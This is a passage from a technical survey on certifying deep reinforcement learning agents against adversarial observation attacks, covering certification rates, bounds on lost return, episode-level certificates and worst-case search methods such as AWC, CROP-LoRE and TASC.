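The agent's return can't exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $1-\rho_\gamma$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this requires fewer than 1 percent of the weighted visits to be uncertified. Published rates can't be used directly in this formula because they weight all steps equally, while $\rho_\gamma$ gives earlier steps more weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63 percent of the weight.

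The same bound follows from a theorem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training agents that must respect safety limits. The theorem bounds the difference in return between two policies in terms of how much they differ, on average, over the states that one of them visits. Treating the attacked agent as the second policy and shifting the rewards to lie between $-R/2$ and $R/2$ gives the bound above.

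Zhang and colleagues start from the same theorem but reach a much weaker conclusion. Their Theorem 5 is

$$\max_{s}\big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_{\pi}(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|.$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under the worst attack. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no action has positive probability under both.

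For a greedy agent, this distance is always 0 or 1, so the right-hand side is $\alpha$ if the adversary can change the action in even one state, including one the agent never visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, which makes the bound useless because the agent's return can't exceed 100. An agent with a certification rate of 0.9999 can get the same bound as one with a rate of 0.

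The proof of Theorem 5 starts with an average over the states that the clean policy visits, then replaces it with a maximum over all states. The maximum makes sense for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted a result that holds from every starting state. If the distribution of starting states is fixed, one can keep the average, which is where the certification rate comes in. In training, Zhang and colleagues also drop the maximum and sum the penalty over sampled states.

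The constant Zhang and colleagues give is also slightly too small, because their proof leaves out the division by $1-\gamma$ in the first term of Achiam and colleagues' bound. Restoring it changes $\alpha$ from 19,802 to 20,000 in the example, which makes no practical difference.

Theorem 5 can be informative for an agent that chooses its actions at random, because the distance can then take any value between 0 and 1. But in this example the distance would have to be below about 0.005 in every state. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify penalizing changes in the policy during training.

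### One dangerous crossing

A delivery robot moves along a sidewalk for 100 steps, one cell per step. In each cell it has to keep to the left or to the right. On the sidewalk, the wrong choice makes it bump into the curb, but it is back in the middle by the next cell. Cell 50 is a road crossing, where the wrong choice puts it in front of a car. An episode fails if a car hits the robot.

Agent A is certified in every cell except the crossing, so its certification rate is 0.99. If some observation within the budget makes it choose the wrong side at the crossing, the adversary can make every episode fail. In that case Agent A reaches the bound derived earlier, which is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

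Agent B is certified only in cells 46 to 55, so its certification rate is 0.10. The adversary may be able to cause 90 bumps, but no attack can make the robot fail, because it still reaches the crossing in a certified state and chooses correctly there.

The guarantee for Agent B depends on the other mistakes being recoverable. If a bump in cell 20 could turn the robot sideways, the robot might reach the road in a state other than the ten certified ones. The adversary could then make it fail at the crossing, even though the clean runs contain only certified states there.

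An identity that Achiam and colleagues use gives the exact loss in terms of action gaps. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the true expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its clean policy without further attacks. Then

$$\text{lost return} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked run}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \big(Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The term in parentheses is the action gap between the agent's usual action and the action it takes under attack. It is zero at every certified state because the two actions are the same there. We can apply the identity to the robot by giving it 1 point for finishing safely and no other reward, and setting $\gamma = 1$. A wrong choice then has a gap of 1 at the crossing and 0 everywhere else, so Agent A can lose the whole point, while Agent B cannot lose any of it.

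Foster and colleagues call the largest such gap over all states and actions the *recoverability parameter*. For certification, only the gaps at uncertified states matter. If none exceeds $\mu$, an attack can take away at most $\mu T$ over $T$ steps. Using this bound requires knowing the gaps at every uncertified state the agent can reach under attack, including states that never appear in clean runs.

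### How the uncertified steps are spread

Even without knowing where the hazards are, we can learn more from the same certificates by recording which episode each uncertified state belongs to. At a certification rate of 0.98, a 200-step episode has four uncertified steps on average. If each step were uncertified independently with probability 0.02, $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8 percent, of episodes would be fully certified. If instead 40 percent of episodes had ten uncertified steps each and the rest had none, 60 percent would be fully certified.

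| Uncertified steps, at a rate of 0.98 | Share of episodes fully certified | Most that an attack can add to the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four in every episode | 0 | 1 |
| Independent at each step | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Ten in each of 40% of episodes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All 200 in 2% of episodes | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Certification is unlikely to be independent across steps, because neighboring states resemble each other, so uncertified steps will probably come in runs. The share of fully certified episodes can still be low. If the car is uncertified every time it overtakes, and it overtakes once in every drive, the share is zero.

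### Counting episodes instead of states

Let $F$ be the probability that a clean run is fully certified. The earlier derivation gives

$$P(\text{failure under attack}) \;\le\; p_0 + (1 - F),$$

with no factor for the length of the episode. This is never worse than the bound based on the certification rate, and often much better. In the example with 60 percent of episodes fully certified, it limits the added risk to 0.4, whereas the other bound gives 4. Foster and colleagues prove a matching result for returns in imitation learning. The copy's loss is at most the range of possible returns times the probability that the copy would disagree with the expert at least once in an episode.

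The share of fully certified episodes is also the same with and without an attack. If a clean run is fully certified, the attacked run is identical; otherwise, both runs reach the same first uncertified state. A clean test therefore also gives the share of fully certified episodes under attack, whereas the certification rate can change as soon as an attack takes the agent to different states. Foster and colleagues rely on the same symmetry when they compare an expert with its copy, since the probability of at least one disagreement is the same along the expert's runs as along the copy's.

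Separate episodes can also count as independent evidence. The Pong agent of Zhang and colleagues won all 50 of its clean games 21–0, with every action certified. If the starts were independent draws, then with 95 percent confidence, no attack within the budget can make it lose more than 5.8 percent of its games. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 games without a loss or an uncertified action.

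*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses whole episodes in a similar way to certify controllers whose actions pass through a safety filter. The user defines an unsafe event and fixes the acceptable risk, the confidence level and the number of episodes before collecting any data. The complete system then runs in independent episodes. The certificate applies only to the controller, environment and distribution of starting states tested, and an estimate of $F$ has the same limits.

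Papers on certified agents usually report only a certification rate over states, as Nie and colleagues do. This rate determines the share of fully certified episodes only when every action is certified or none is.

Several papers certify whole episodes, but with measures other than the share of episodes that are fully certified. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* gives the largest budget at which its method can prove that a drive of 5, 10 or 15 steps stays safe. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) reports a certified worst-case return, averaged over 25 starting states. *CAMP in the Odyssey* and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certify expected performance when the adversary has one budget for the whole episode.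 Anyone who computes a certification rate already has the data to compute the share of fully certified episodes.

A low share is not evidence that an agent will fail. Agents A and B both have a share of zero because each has at least one uncertified cell in every episode, but only Agent A can fail. To tell whether agents like these can fail, we have to work out what the adversary can do after the first uncertified step.

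## How the rate depends on the states the clean policy visits

After the first uncertified step, an attack can take the agent into states that it never visits without an attack, and the certification rate does not include those states.

### An average weighted by visits

Let $c_\varepsilon(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is certified at budget $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the visitation distribution of the clean policy, meaning the expected number of visits to $s$ in an episode divided by the expected length of an episode. Over many clean runs, the pooled certification rate approaches

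$$\rho(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, c_\varepsilon(s).$$

Under an adversary $\nu$, the agent visits states according to a different distribution, $d_{\pi,\nu}$, and the share of certified states becomes

$$\rho(\pi,\nu) = \sum_s d_{\pi,\nu}(s)\, c_\varepsilon(s).$$

Both formulas use the same certificates, because these depend only on the network, the verifier and the budget. An attack changes only the weight on each state, which is how often the agent visits it. The two rates can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between the two state distributions, which is the share of the agent's time that the attack moves from some states to others.

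Suppose a warehouse robot drives along a corridor for 40 steps, crosses a junction in 5 steps, and drives along the corridor for another 55 steps to its destination. All 95 corridor states are certified, but only 2 of the 5 junction states are. The certification rate is 0.97.

The junction is a ring of five cells, and the robot should leave it at the last one. Suppose that cell is uncertified and the adversary can make the robot go around again instead of leaving. If the adversary does this until the episode ends at step 100, the robot spends 40 steps in the corridor and 60 at the junction. Each lap visits the same two certified states, so 24 of the 60 junction steps are certified. The rate on the states visited is now (40 + 24)/100, or 0.64.

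In this example the rate can't fall below 0.40 under any attack, because no attack changes the first 40 steps. It could come close to 0.40 if the adversary could hold the robot in a single uncertified cell.

An attack can also raise the rate. If an attack at the first uncertified cell makes the robot turn into a storeroom where every state is certified, 99 of the 100 steps are certified, but the robot never makes its delivery. A high rate on attacked runs therefore doesn't prove success either.

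### Idle time and easy states

If the robot now waits at its charging dock for 900 steps before each trip, and those states are all certified, the clean rate rises to 997/1,000, or 0.997. The robot still passes through three uncertified states on each trip, and the adversary can still trap it at the junction. The bound on failure computed from the number of steps and the rate doesn't improve either, because $T(1-\rho)$ is 3 in both cases.

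The same effect can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose driver A overtakes 10 percent of the time and is certified in 80 percent of those states, while driver B overtakes 40 percent of the time and is certified in 90 percent of them. Both spend the rest of their time on the open road, where they are always certified. Driver A has the higher overall rate, 0.98 against 0.96, although B is harder to disturb while overtaking.

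One can separate the two causes by running both verifications on the states that A visits:

$$\rho_A-\rho_B = \underbrace{\sum_s d_A(s)\,[c_A(s)-c_B(s)]}_{\text{different networks, same states}} + \underbrace{\sum_s [d_A(s)-d_B(s)]\,c_B(s)}_{\text{same network, different states}}.$$

Here the difference between the networks is −0.01 and the difference between the states is +0.03, so A's lead comes entirely from spending more time on the open road.

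### Training concentrates on visited states

Training for robustness tends to produce certificates in the states that the rate later counts. Zhang and colleagues sum their penalty over sampled states, not over all possible ones. For a Q-network, it is

$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{batch}} \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\},$$

where $c$ is the small lead that the preferred action $a^*$ needs before the penalty stops falling.

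This sum counts a state many times if the agent often visits it during training, and omits states the agent never reaches. The weights don't exactly match how often the final clean policy visits each state, because the stored states come from earlier versions of the agent, which also tried random actions, and the training method replays some states more often than others. Exploration therefore covers some states away from the clean path, but no one has checked whether these include the states an attack would lead to.

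Training on attacked runs is not always enough to solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a DQN trained with attacks on half of its frames. On Freeway it scored 25.4 without an attack and 0 with one, and its certification rate was 0.

Nie and colleagues train and test on even more similar states. For video games, they train SortRL on 100,000 states from its teacher's clean runs and enlarge the margin only where SortRL agrees with the teacher. They compute the certification rate on SortRL's own clean runs, which visit nearly the same states if SortRL copies the teacher well. The limit on how fast SortRL's scores can change holds in every state, but training doesn't ensure a margin large enough for certification in unfamiliar ones.

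Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, provides evidence that this mismatch can matter. Four robots share one policy and try to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid, and each robot sees only the cells near it. Ahmed first trained a fairly robust teacher, then trained a student on the teacher's trajectories with a penalty for small certified radii. Ahmed also trained a third agent with the same kind of penalty, but applied it to the states that agent visited during its own training.

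| Agent | Mean certified radius | Robots reaching goals, no attack | Robots reaching goals, worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's states | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| Agent trained on its own states | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |

The student has the largest certified radius and by far the worst results. Ahmed attributes this to the student drifting into states that the teacher never visited, where it has learned nothing useful. The student matched the teacher almost perfectly during training, which supports this explanation. The table shows that the average radius over visited states can rise while performance collapses. It does not show certified actions leading to failure, because the radii apply to a smoothed version of each policy, while the success figures are for the unsmoothed policy.

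### Perfect rates from ignoring the observation

A policy can get a high certification rate by taking the same action nearly everywhere. We can compare such policies exactly in the three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues, where the adversary can show the agent any state in place of any other. In each state, the agent either stays or moves to the next state in a circle. It earns 1 point for moving out of state 1 and 1 point for staying in state 2 or state 3.

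A deterministic policy has a certification rate of 1 here if it uses only one action and 0 if it uses both, because in the second case the adversary can always show it a state in which it would choose the other action.

| Policy | Certification rate | Return without attack, from states 1, 2, 3 | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
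| Always stay | 1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 1 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | Not defined for random actions | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The "always stay" policy has a perfect certification rate from every starting state, but it earns nothing from state 1 and the maximum from the other two. Even a perfect rate therefore gives no information about the return unless one also knows the clean return from the same starting states.

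Published agents on the Atari game Freeway show a milder version of the problem. The player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. Oikarinen and colleagues trained two versions of RADIAL-DQN. Their main version penalizes overlap between the output bounds of different actions, and the other minimizes an upper bound on the usual training loss under perturbation. Nie and colleagues add results for SortRL and for WocaR-DQN, an agent trained to improve an estimate of its worst-case reward.

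| Agent on Freeway | Clean reward | Reward under PGD, 1/255 | Reward under PGD, 5/255 | Certification rate, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.65 | 1.000 |
| RADIAL-DQN, loss bound | 21.75 | 21.75 | 21.75 | 1.000 |
| RADIAL-DQN, overlap penalty | 33.2 | 33.35 | 29.1 | 0.998 |
| WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.2 | 21.1 | 0.999 |
| SortRL | 33.91 | 33.83 | 33.92 | 0.999 |

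The two agents with a rate of 1.000 have the lowest clean rewards. The loss-bound version of RADIAL-DQN earns over a third less reward than the standard agent, and its certification rate is only 0.002 higher than the overlap version's. High rates don't require poor play, though, since SortRL matches the standard DQN's clean reward with a rate of 0.999.

The loss-bound agent's reward is 21.75 in every column, with the same reported error of 0.28. An agent that always moved the chicken forward would produce this pattern, because an attack could not change its actions. Counting the agent's actions would show whether it does this. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect a similar collapse in a RoadRunner agent trained with a stricter margin, which scored 4,870 at every budget they tried.

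Such policies would be easy to spot if papers reported how often the agent takes each action and the score of the best policy that always takes the same action. A certification rate well above that of other agents means little if the agent's reward is no higher than that baseline.

### How precisely a test measures the rate

Even for clean runs, the reported rate is only an estimate. A common formula for the standard error of a proportion treats all $N$ states as independent:

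$$\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)/N}.$$

For ten drives of 40 steps with 392 certified states, this gives an error of 0.007. The real error depends on how the eight uncertified states are spread among the drives.

If all eight uncertified states occur in one drive, that drive has a rate of 0.80 and the other nine have a rate of 1. The standard error calculated from the ten drives is then 0.020, almost three times what it would be if the 400 states were independent. The 400 states therefore carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. If eight drives have one uncertified state each, the standard error is only 0.003. This can happen when every drive includes one difficult maneuver.

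*Resampling by episode* takes this into account by drawing ten drives at random from the ten in the test, allowing repeats, and computing the pooled rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results give an approximate confidence interval. In the case with one bad drive, the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.00. Resampling individual states would give a much narrower interval because it would sample the bad drive's states separately.

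Resampling whole episodes also shows when a few long ones dominate the average, because the resampled rates then vary widely. Suppose nine drives crash after 20 steps, with 15 of those steps certified, and a tenth lasts 1,000 steps and is fully certified. The pooled rate is 0.96, although a quarter of the states are uncertified in nine of the ten drives. About 35 percent of the resamples leave out the long drive, and their rate is 0.75.

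Resampling can't account for situations that did not occur in the test. If 2 percent of episodes begin in some unusual way, such as with a car blocking both lanes, a test of 50 episodes has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. For a test of 20 episodes, the number that Oikarinen and colleagues used on Atari, the chance is 67 percent. When every state in the test is certified, every resample gives a rate of 1.000, so resampling doesn't measure the uncertainty. The limit on the share of episodes with an uncertified state is more useful in that case.

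A method from robotics could give a guarantee for a whole episode from a modest number of runs. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms whose camera may shift slightly. For each run, the method draws one random camera position and records the largest change in the robot's action over all the states in that run. It then sorts these largest changes and chooses a limit that holds for a new run with a stated probability. This technique, split conformal calibration, treats each run as one observation, so the guarantee holds however strongly the states within a run depend on each other.

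The same calculation would work for certified radii. One would record the smallest certified radius in each of 99 clean runs and take the fifth-smallest. With a probability of at least 95 percent, every state in a new clean run from the same distribution is certified at that radius. No attack within that radius can change a fully certified run, so the guarantee carries over to attacked runs. In Huang and colleagues' setting, the guarantee covers only camera positions drawn at random, not ones that an adversary picks.

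### Attacked runs, new levels and shifted starts

In a simulator, one can easily measure the certification rate under a given attack by running the attack, recording the true states and applying the same verifier to them. The result describes only that attack, since another adversary could lead the agent to different states, but a large gap between the clean and attacked rates would be a useful warning. If an agent's clean rate is 1.000, this test is unnecessary for the starts already checked.

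No published study appears to make this comparison or report certification rates on new game levels or from deliberately shifted starting states.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that runs during an attack. The agent receives a corrupted observation, computes the lowest Q-value each action could have if the true state is within the budget of that observation, and takes the action for which this value is highest. A later paper on the same approach, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports fewer collisions under attack in a navigation task. These methods bound the value of each action but don't measure how often the original policy's action is certified.

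A deployed agent could estimate such a count without seeing the true state. If its action is the same for every observation within $2\varepsilon$ of the one it receives, the true state must be certified at $\varepsilon$, because that region contains every observation the adversary could have shown. The test is stricter than necessary, so the resulting rate would be a lower bound.

The best available evidence for new levels is reward. Nie and colleagues tested SortRL on Jumper, a game that generates its own levels. The agent scored 9.10 on the levels used for training and 4.65 on the full range of levels, and a PGD attack at 5/255 changed neither score. This suggests that its resistance to attacks carries over to unfamiliar levels better than its skill does. However, an agent that is already playing badly has less reward to lose, so a certification rate for each set of levels would be a more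 direct test.

In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) test agents on new tasks with shifted starts and goals. Their certificate is a learned function that should fall steadily as the agent approaches its goal and be negative in unsafe states. They compute the share of visited states that violate these rules, and agents with fewer violations solve more of the new tasks. The study has no adversary, and a violation doesn't mean that an observation error could change the agent's action. Part of the correlation comes from how violations are counted, because every step after an agent enters an unsafe state counts as one.

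Another approach is to count failures on disturbed runs instead of computing certificates. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports 10,000 episodes for each noise setting on a simulated navigation task. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, failed in 10.6 percent of episodes without noise and in 31.8 percent with the strongest noise on its observations. These figures include any effect of the agent moving into unfamiliar states. But the noise is random, so an adversary could cause more failures.

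## Worst-case episodes found by exhaustive search

In a simulator, one can try every wrong action an adversary might be able to cause, and so look for the failures that random noise misses.

### Following every possible action

A verifier that can't certify a state can often still rule out some of the actions there. Oikarinen and colleagues compute a lower bound $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ on each action's score over all observations within the budget. They treat an action as possible if its upper bound is at least as high as every action's lower bound:

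$$A_\varepsilon(s) = \{a : \overline{Q}(s,a) \ge \max_b \underline{Q}(s,b)\}.$$

An action outside this set always scores lower than some other action, so no observation within the budget can make the agent choose it. If the set contains only one action, the state is certified.

The set can include actions the agent would never take, because it relies on a separate range for each action. In the small two-action network used earlier, both actions count as possible at a budget of 0.1, although the agent always moves left.

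The *absolute worst-case reward* (AWC) is the lowest return over all sequences of possible actions. The search for it has five steps:

1. Put the starting state on a list, with a return of 0.
2. Take a state off the list and compute its possible actions.
3. For each possible action, run the simulator for one step from that state and add the reward to the return so far.
4. If the episode has ended, keep its return if it is the lowest yet. Otherwise, put the new state on the list.
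5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

If the policy and the environment are deterministic, every attack within the budget produces one of these sequences, so the worst-case return can't be lower than AWC. The worst-case return can be higher, because loose bounds may include an action that no allowed observation would cause. With an exact verifier, the worst-case return equals AWC, since the adversary has its full budget at every step and can cause any combination of possible actions.

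In a random environment, one can fix the simulator's seed, run the search, and average the results over many seeds. This average is a conservative estimate because each search in effect lets the adversary know every chance event in advance.

The number of sequences to search grows exponentially with the number of uncertified states. If each sequence passes through $n$ uncertified states with $m$ possible actions at each, there are $m^n$ sequences. With three possible actions, that is 59,049 sequences for 10 uncertified states and about 3.5 billion for 20.

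The clean run isn't enough to determine $n$, because each wrong action can lead to new uncertified states. For a 40-step drive with only the first state of the clean run uncertified, the search may still have to check more than $10^{27}$ action sequences if all five actions are possible there and in every state off the clean path. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that when a method certifies one action at a time, a failed guarantee at even one step makes the bound on total reward useless or impractical to compute.

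Some problems are much easier because different sequences lead back to the same state. The search then has to explore that state only once. Writing $W_t(s)$ for the lowest return still obtainable from state $s$ at step $t$, and $f$ for the simulator's transition,

$$W_t(s) = \min_{a \in A_\varepsilon(s)} \big[R(s,a) + W_{t+1}(f(s,a))\big].$$

Agent B, a delivery robot certified only in the ten cells around the road crossing, shows how much this can shorten the search. Its 90 uncertified cells allow $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, sequences of left and right. But the robot is back in the middle by the next cell whichever side it takes, so the search needs to check only 190 moves to prove that no attack can make it fail.

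### A greedy shortcut

Oikarinen and colleagues also propose the *greedy worst-case reward* (GWC), which follows a single sequence of actions. At each step, it computes the possible actions as before, takes the one with the lowest score at the true state, and adds up the rewards. If the agent outputs action probabilities, it takes the possible action with the lowest probability. The amount of computation grows linearly with episode length, so GWC is practical for full-length games.

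AWC covers the greedy sequence along with others, so GWC can't be lower than AWC. GWC can be higher because a Q-value estimates the return if the attack stops after the current step, whereas the adversary will continue to attack.

Suppose the car on the highway has survived 20 steps and has 20 points. Three actions are possible, and the network assigns a value of 20 to moving left, 19 to slowing down and 12 to moving right. The greedy procedure moves right. The car enters a lane where every state is certified, earns 12 more points and then crashes, for a total of 32. The full search also tries slowing down, which earns 1 point and puts the car in an uncertified state where it can speed up into the truck. That sequence ends with 21 points, so AWC is at most 21 while GWC is 32.

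GWC can also be lower than the true worst-case return if loose bounds let the procedure take a harmful action that the adversary can't cause. It is therefore an estimate, and a high GWC doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

### The Freeway test

Oikarinen and colleagues compared AWC, GWC and the certification rate in one small experiment. They ran their RADIAL-DQN agent on the opening of Freeway and checked whether the chicken completed its first crossing within 80 frames. They kept the task short because the computation AWC requires grows exponentially with episode length. A run counted as a success under AWC only if every sequence of possible actions earned the point for crossing, and under GWC if the greedy sequence did.

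The limit is 80 frames in the main text but 80 steps in an appendix caption. The agent acts once every four frames, so it makes either 20 or 80 decisions. Freeway has three actions, which gives up to 3.5 billion sequences for 20 decisions or about $10^{38}$ for 80. The actual search was much smaller because, at the usual budget, this agent is certified in nearly all the states it visits, and because a branch can stop as soon as it earns the point.

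At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, GWC matched AWC in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes, probably 20 at each budget, since the results are averages over 20 runs. In the other three, the greedy sequence earned the point but some other sequence didn't. Oikarinen and colleagues give no units for the budgets, which are probably multiples of 1/255. They found that GWC correlated more strongly with AWC than the certification rate did, but they give no correlation coefficient.

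Three mismatches in 40 episodes are consistent with an error rate from about 2 to 20 percent. That range assumes the episodes are independent, which they aren't if both budgets used the same starts. The game may also favor the greedy procedure. Holding the chicken back delays the crossing, so the action that looks worst now is usually also bad in the long run. A game where a small early mistake leads to a large later loss would be a harder test of GWC.

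The certification rate result comes from one agent tested at several budgets. Neither the rate nor AWC can rise as the budget grows, so some correlation is guaranteed. The experiment doesn't test whether agents with higher rates have better worst cases at a fixed budget. The weaker correlation is still easy to explain, since one uncertified state barely lowers the rate but can make the whole run count as a failure.

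### One search for every budget

AWC requires a new search for each budget. Wu and colleagues avoid this with CROP-LoRE, a search that gives a lower bound on the return at every budget up to a chosen limit. It applies to their smoothed policy, which averages Q-values over random noise.

The search needs to know when each wrong action becomes possible, so they extend the certified radius to lower-ranked actions. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the actions in order of smoothed value, and let $p(a)$ be the smoothed value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 4 defines

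$$r^k = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(p(a_1)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p(a_{k+1})\big)\Big].$$

At any budget below $r^k$, the agent's action must be one of the top $k$. The ordinary certified radius is $r^1$. For the car behind the truck, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and values between 0 and 40, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Action | Smoothed value | Budget at which the search must include it |
|---|---|---|
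| Move left | 31 | 0 |
| Slow down | 30 | 0.004 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0.064 |
| Move right | 9 | 0.076 |
| Speed up | 4 | 0.102 |

At a budget of 0.05 this state is uncertified, but the only mistake the adversary can cause is slowing down, which loses about 1 point. Speeding up into the truck becomes possible only at 0.102. Under the formula, an action with a lower value always takes a larger budget to cause. When the smoothed values are accurate, harmful mistakes therefore require larger errors than harmless ones. But if the network overrates a dangerous action, even a small error could cause it.

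CROP-LoRE starts at a budget of zero, where only the clean episode is possible. At every state along that episode, it stores the alternative actions in a priority queue, a list sorted by the budget at which each becomes possible. It then raises the budget to the smallest value in the queue and takes the corresponding action. From there it follows every action possible at the new budget to the end of the episode, and adds the remaining alternatives to the queue. The lowest return found so far is the certified bound until the budget reaches the next value in the queue. No new action becomes possible between neighboring values, so the search covers all budgets in a finite number of steps.

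To reduce the work, the search reuses its results when it encounters the same state again, and it abandons a branch once its return reaches the lowest found so far. Abandoning branches this way works only if rewards are never negative, because otherwise the return could still fall. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the scoring of one game so that losing a ball carries no penalty. They call the game Freeway, but it must be Pong, since Freeway has no ball.

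Exhaustive search requires a deterministic environment and a simulator that can return to earlier states. Wu and colleagues make Atari games deterministic by fixing the random seed. The resulting bound applies to only one starting state.

The search is slow even with the shortcuts. Smoothing one state requires 10,000 passes through the network and takes 2 to 9 seconds. Whole searches took from a few hours to five days, and five days is enough for roughly 48,000 to 216,000 states. Wu and colleagues limited the Atari searches to 200 steps. They searched only 10 steps on the highway and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, because the agent earns rewards so often. A highway episode can last 30 steps, so the bound doesn't cover crashes after step 10.

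Sampling error also accumulates over the search. Wu and colleagues give the final bound a confidence of $(1-\alpha)^N$, where $N$ is the number of explored states in which the adversary might act. With their $\alpha = 0.05$, the confidence is below 50 percent for 14 such states and below 1 percent for 100. They argue that $N$ is usually small because real attackers can disturb only a few steps, but the adversary in their analysis can disturb every step. A smaller $\alpha$ solves the problem but requires moderately more noise samples, as it does for a single episode.

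The bounds are often informative on Freeway. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.2, the RADIAL agent provably scores at least 2 points in the first 200 steps with $\sigma = 0.75$, but the guarantee drops to 1 point with $\sigma = 1.0$. If the inputs are the usual 84 by 84 images, a budget of 1.2 is well above the 0.33 needed to cover every error of up to 1/255 per pixel. Over a wide range of budgets, a PGD attack lowered the return exactly to the certified bound, so the bound can't be improved there.

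On Pong, the bound is above zero only with little smoothing noise and over a small range of budgets. A bound of zero might mean that an adversary can stop the agent from scoring, or that the search included too many actions the adversary can't cause. Wu and colleagues also found clear gaps between the bounds and the returns under attack for some highway agents, which could come from loose bounds or weak attacks.

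RADIAL has the highest bounds on Freeway, and the convex version of SA-DQN has the highest on Pong. Each also has the largest certified radii on that game. The two measures agree partly because CROP-LoRE uses the same radii to determine which actions are possible.

### Searching for collisions

A search can also look for unsafe states directly, without adding up rewards. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* introduces an algorithm for this, tree-based adversarial safety certification (TASC). The user defines the unsafe states and a number of steps, and TASC returns a budget within which no attack can bring the agent to an unsafe state in that many steps. This budget is a lower bound on the true limit, whereas an attack that searches for the least noise needed to cause a failure gives an upper bound.

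The driving agents in the experiments consist of two networks. The first estimates the positions of other cars from an image, and the second computes Q-values from those positions. TASC first bounds the estimated positions over all images within the budget, then bounds the Q-values over every combination of positions in that range to get a set of possible actions. This set may include actions that no image within the budget can produce, since some combinations of positions may not come from any such image.

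TASC tries budgets in increasing order. If the clean drive is unsafe, the certified budget is zero. Otherwise, at each budget, it goes through the states of the clean drive and recomputes the possible actions. When a new action becomes possible, it first checks how the drive would continue without further attacks, then explores all the other possible actions on that branch. As soon as it finds an unsafe state, it stops and returns the previous budget.

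The guarantee requires the action sets to include every action the adversary can cause. If the sets are also exact, the returned budget falls short of the true limit by no more than the largest gap between budgets on the list. The guarantee also requires TASC to recheck branches it explored at smaller budgets, because new actions can become possible there too. The proof assumes this rechecking, but the algorithm as described can skip everything below a state whose own action set hasn't changed.

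The experiments cover three driving scenarios: a three-lane highway, a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, and a highway with an exit. A drive is unsafe if the car collides or comes within 1 distance unit of another vehicle. The searches covered 5, 10 or 15 steps and could examine at most 500 states, a limit they reached in only a few cases.

TASC examined less than 5 percent of the full tree even at a short horizon, and less than 0.01 percent at 10 steps. The limit of 500 states alone guarantees the second figure, because the full 10-step tree has about 12 million states with the five actions usual in this simulator. Most searches finished before reaching the limit, which is more informative, though some may have finished early because they quickly found an unsafe state.

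Agents trained without attacks earned high rewards, but neither they nor agents with basic adversarial training received a meaningful safety certificate. The most consistent method, which combined RADIAL's loss with a penalty on how far an attack can shift the estimated positions, achieved high rewards and good safety certificates in all three scenarios. The study doesn't include certification rates, so we can't tell from it whether agents with higher rates stay safe at larger budgets. The two measures treat harmless mistakes differently, because an uncertified state always lowers the certification rate but lowers the budget from TASC only if some branch from it reaches an unsafe state.

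### Bounds on total reward without a search

Searching over actions usually takes too much computation for long episodes. Several methods instead bound how much an attack can change the total reward, while allowing individual actions to change.

In *policy smoothing*, the method of Kumar and colleagues, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode, which it can divide among the steps as it likes:

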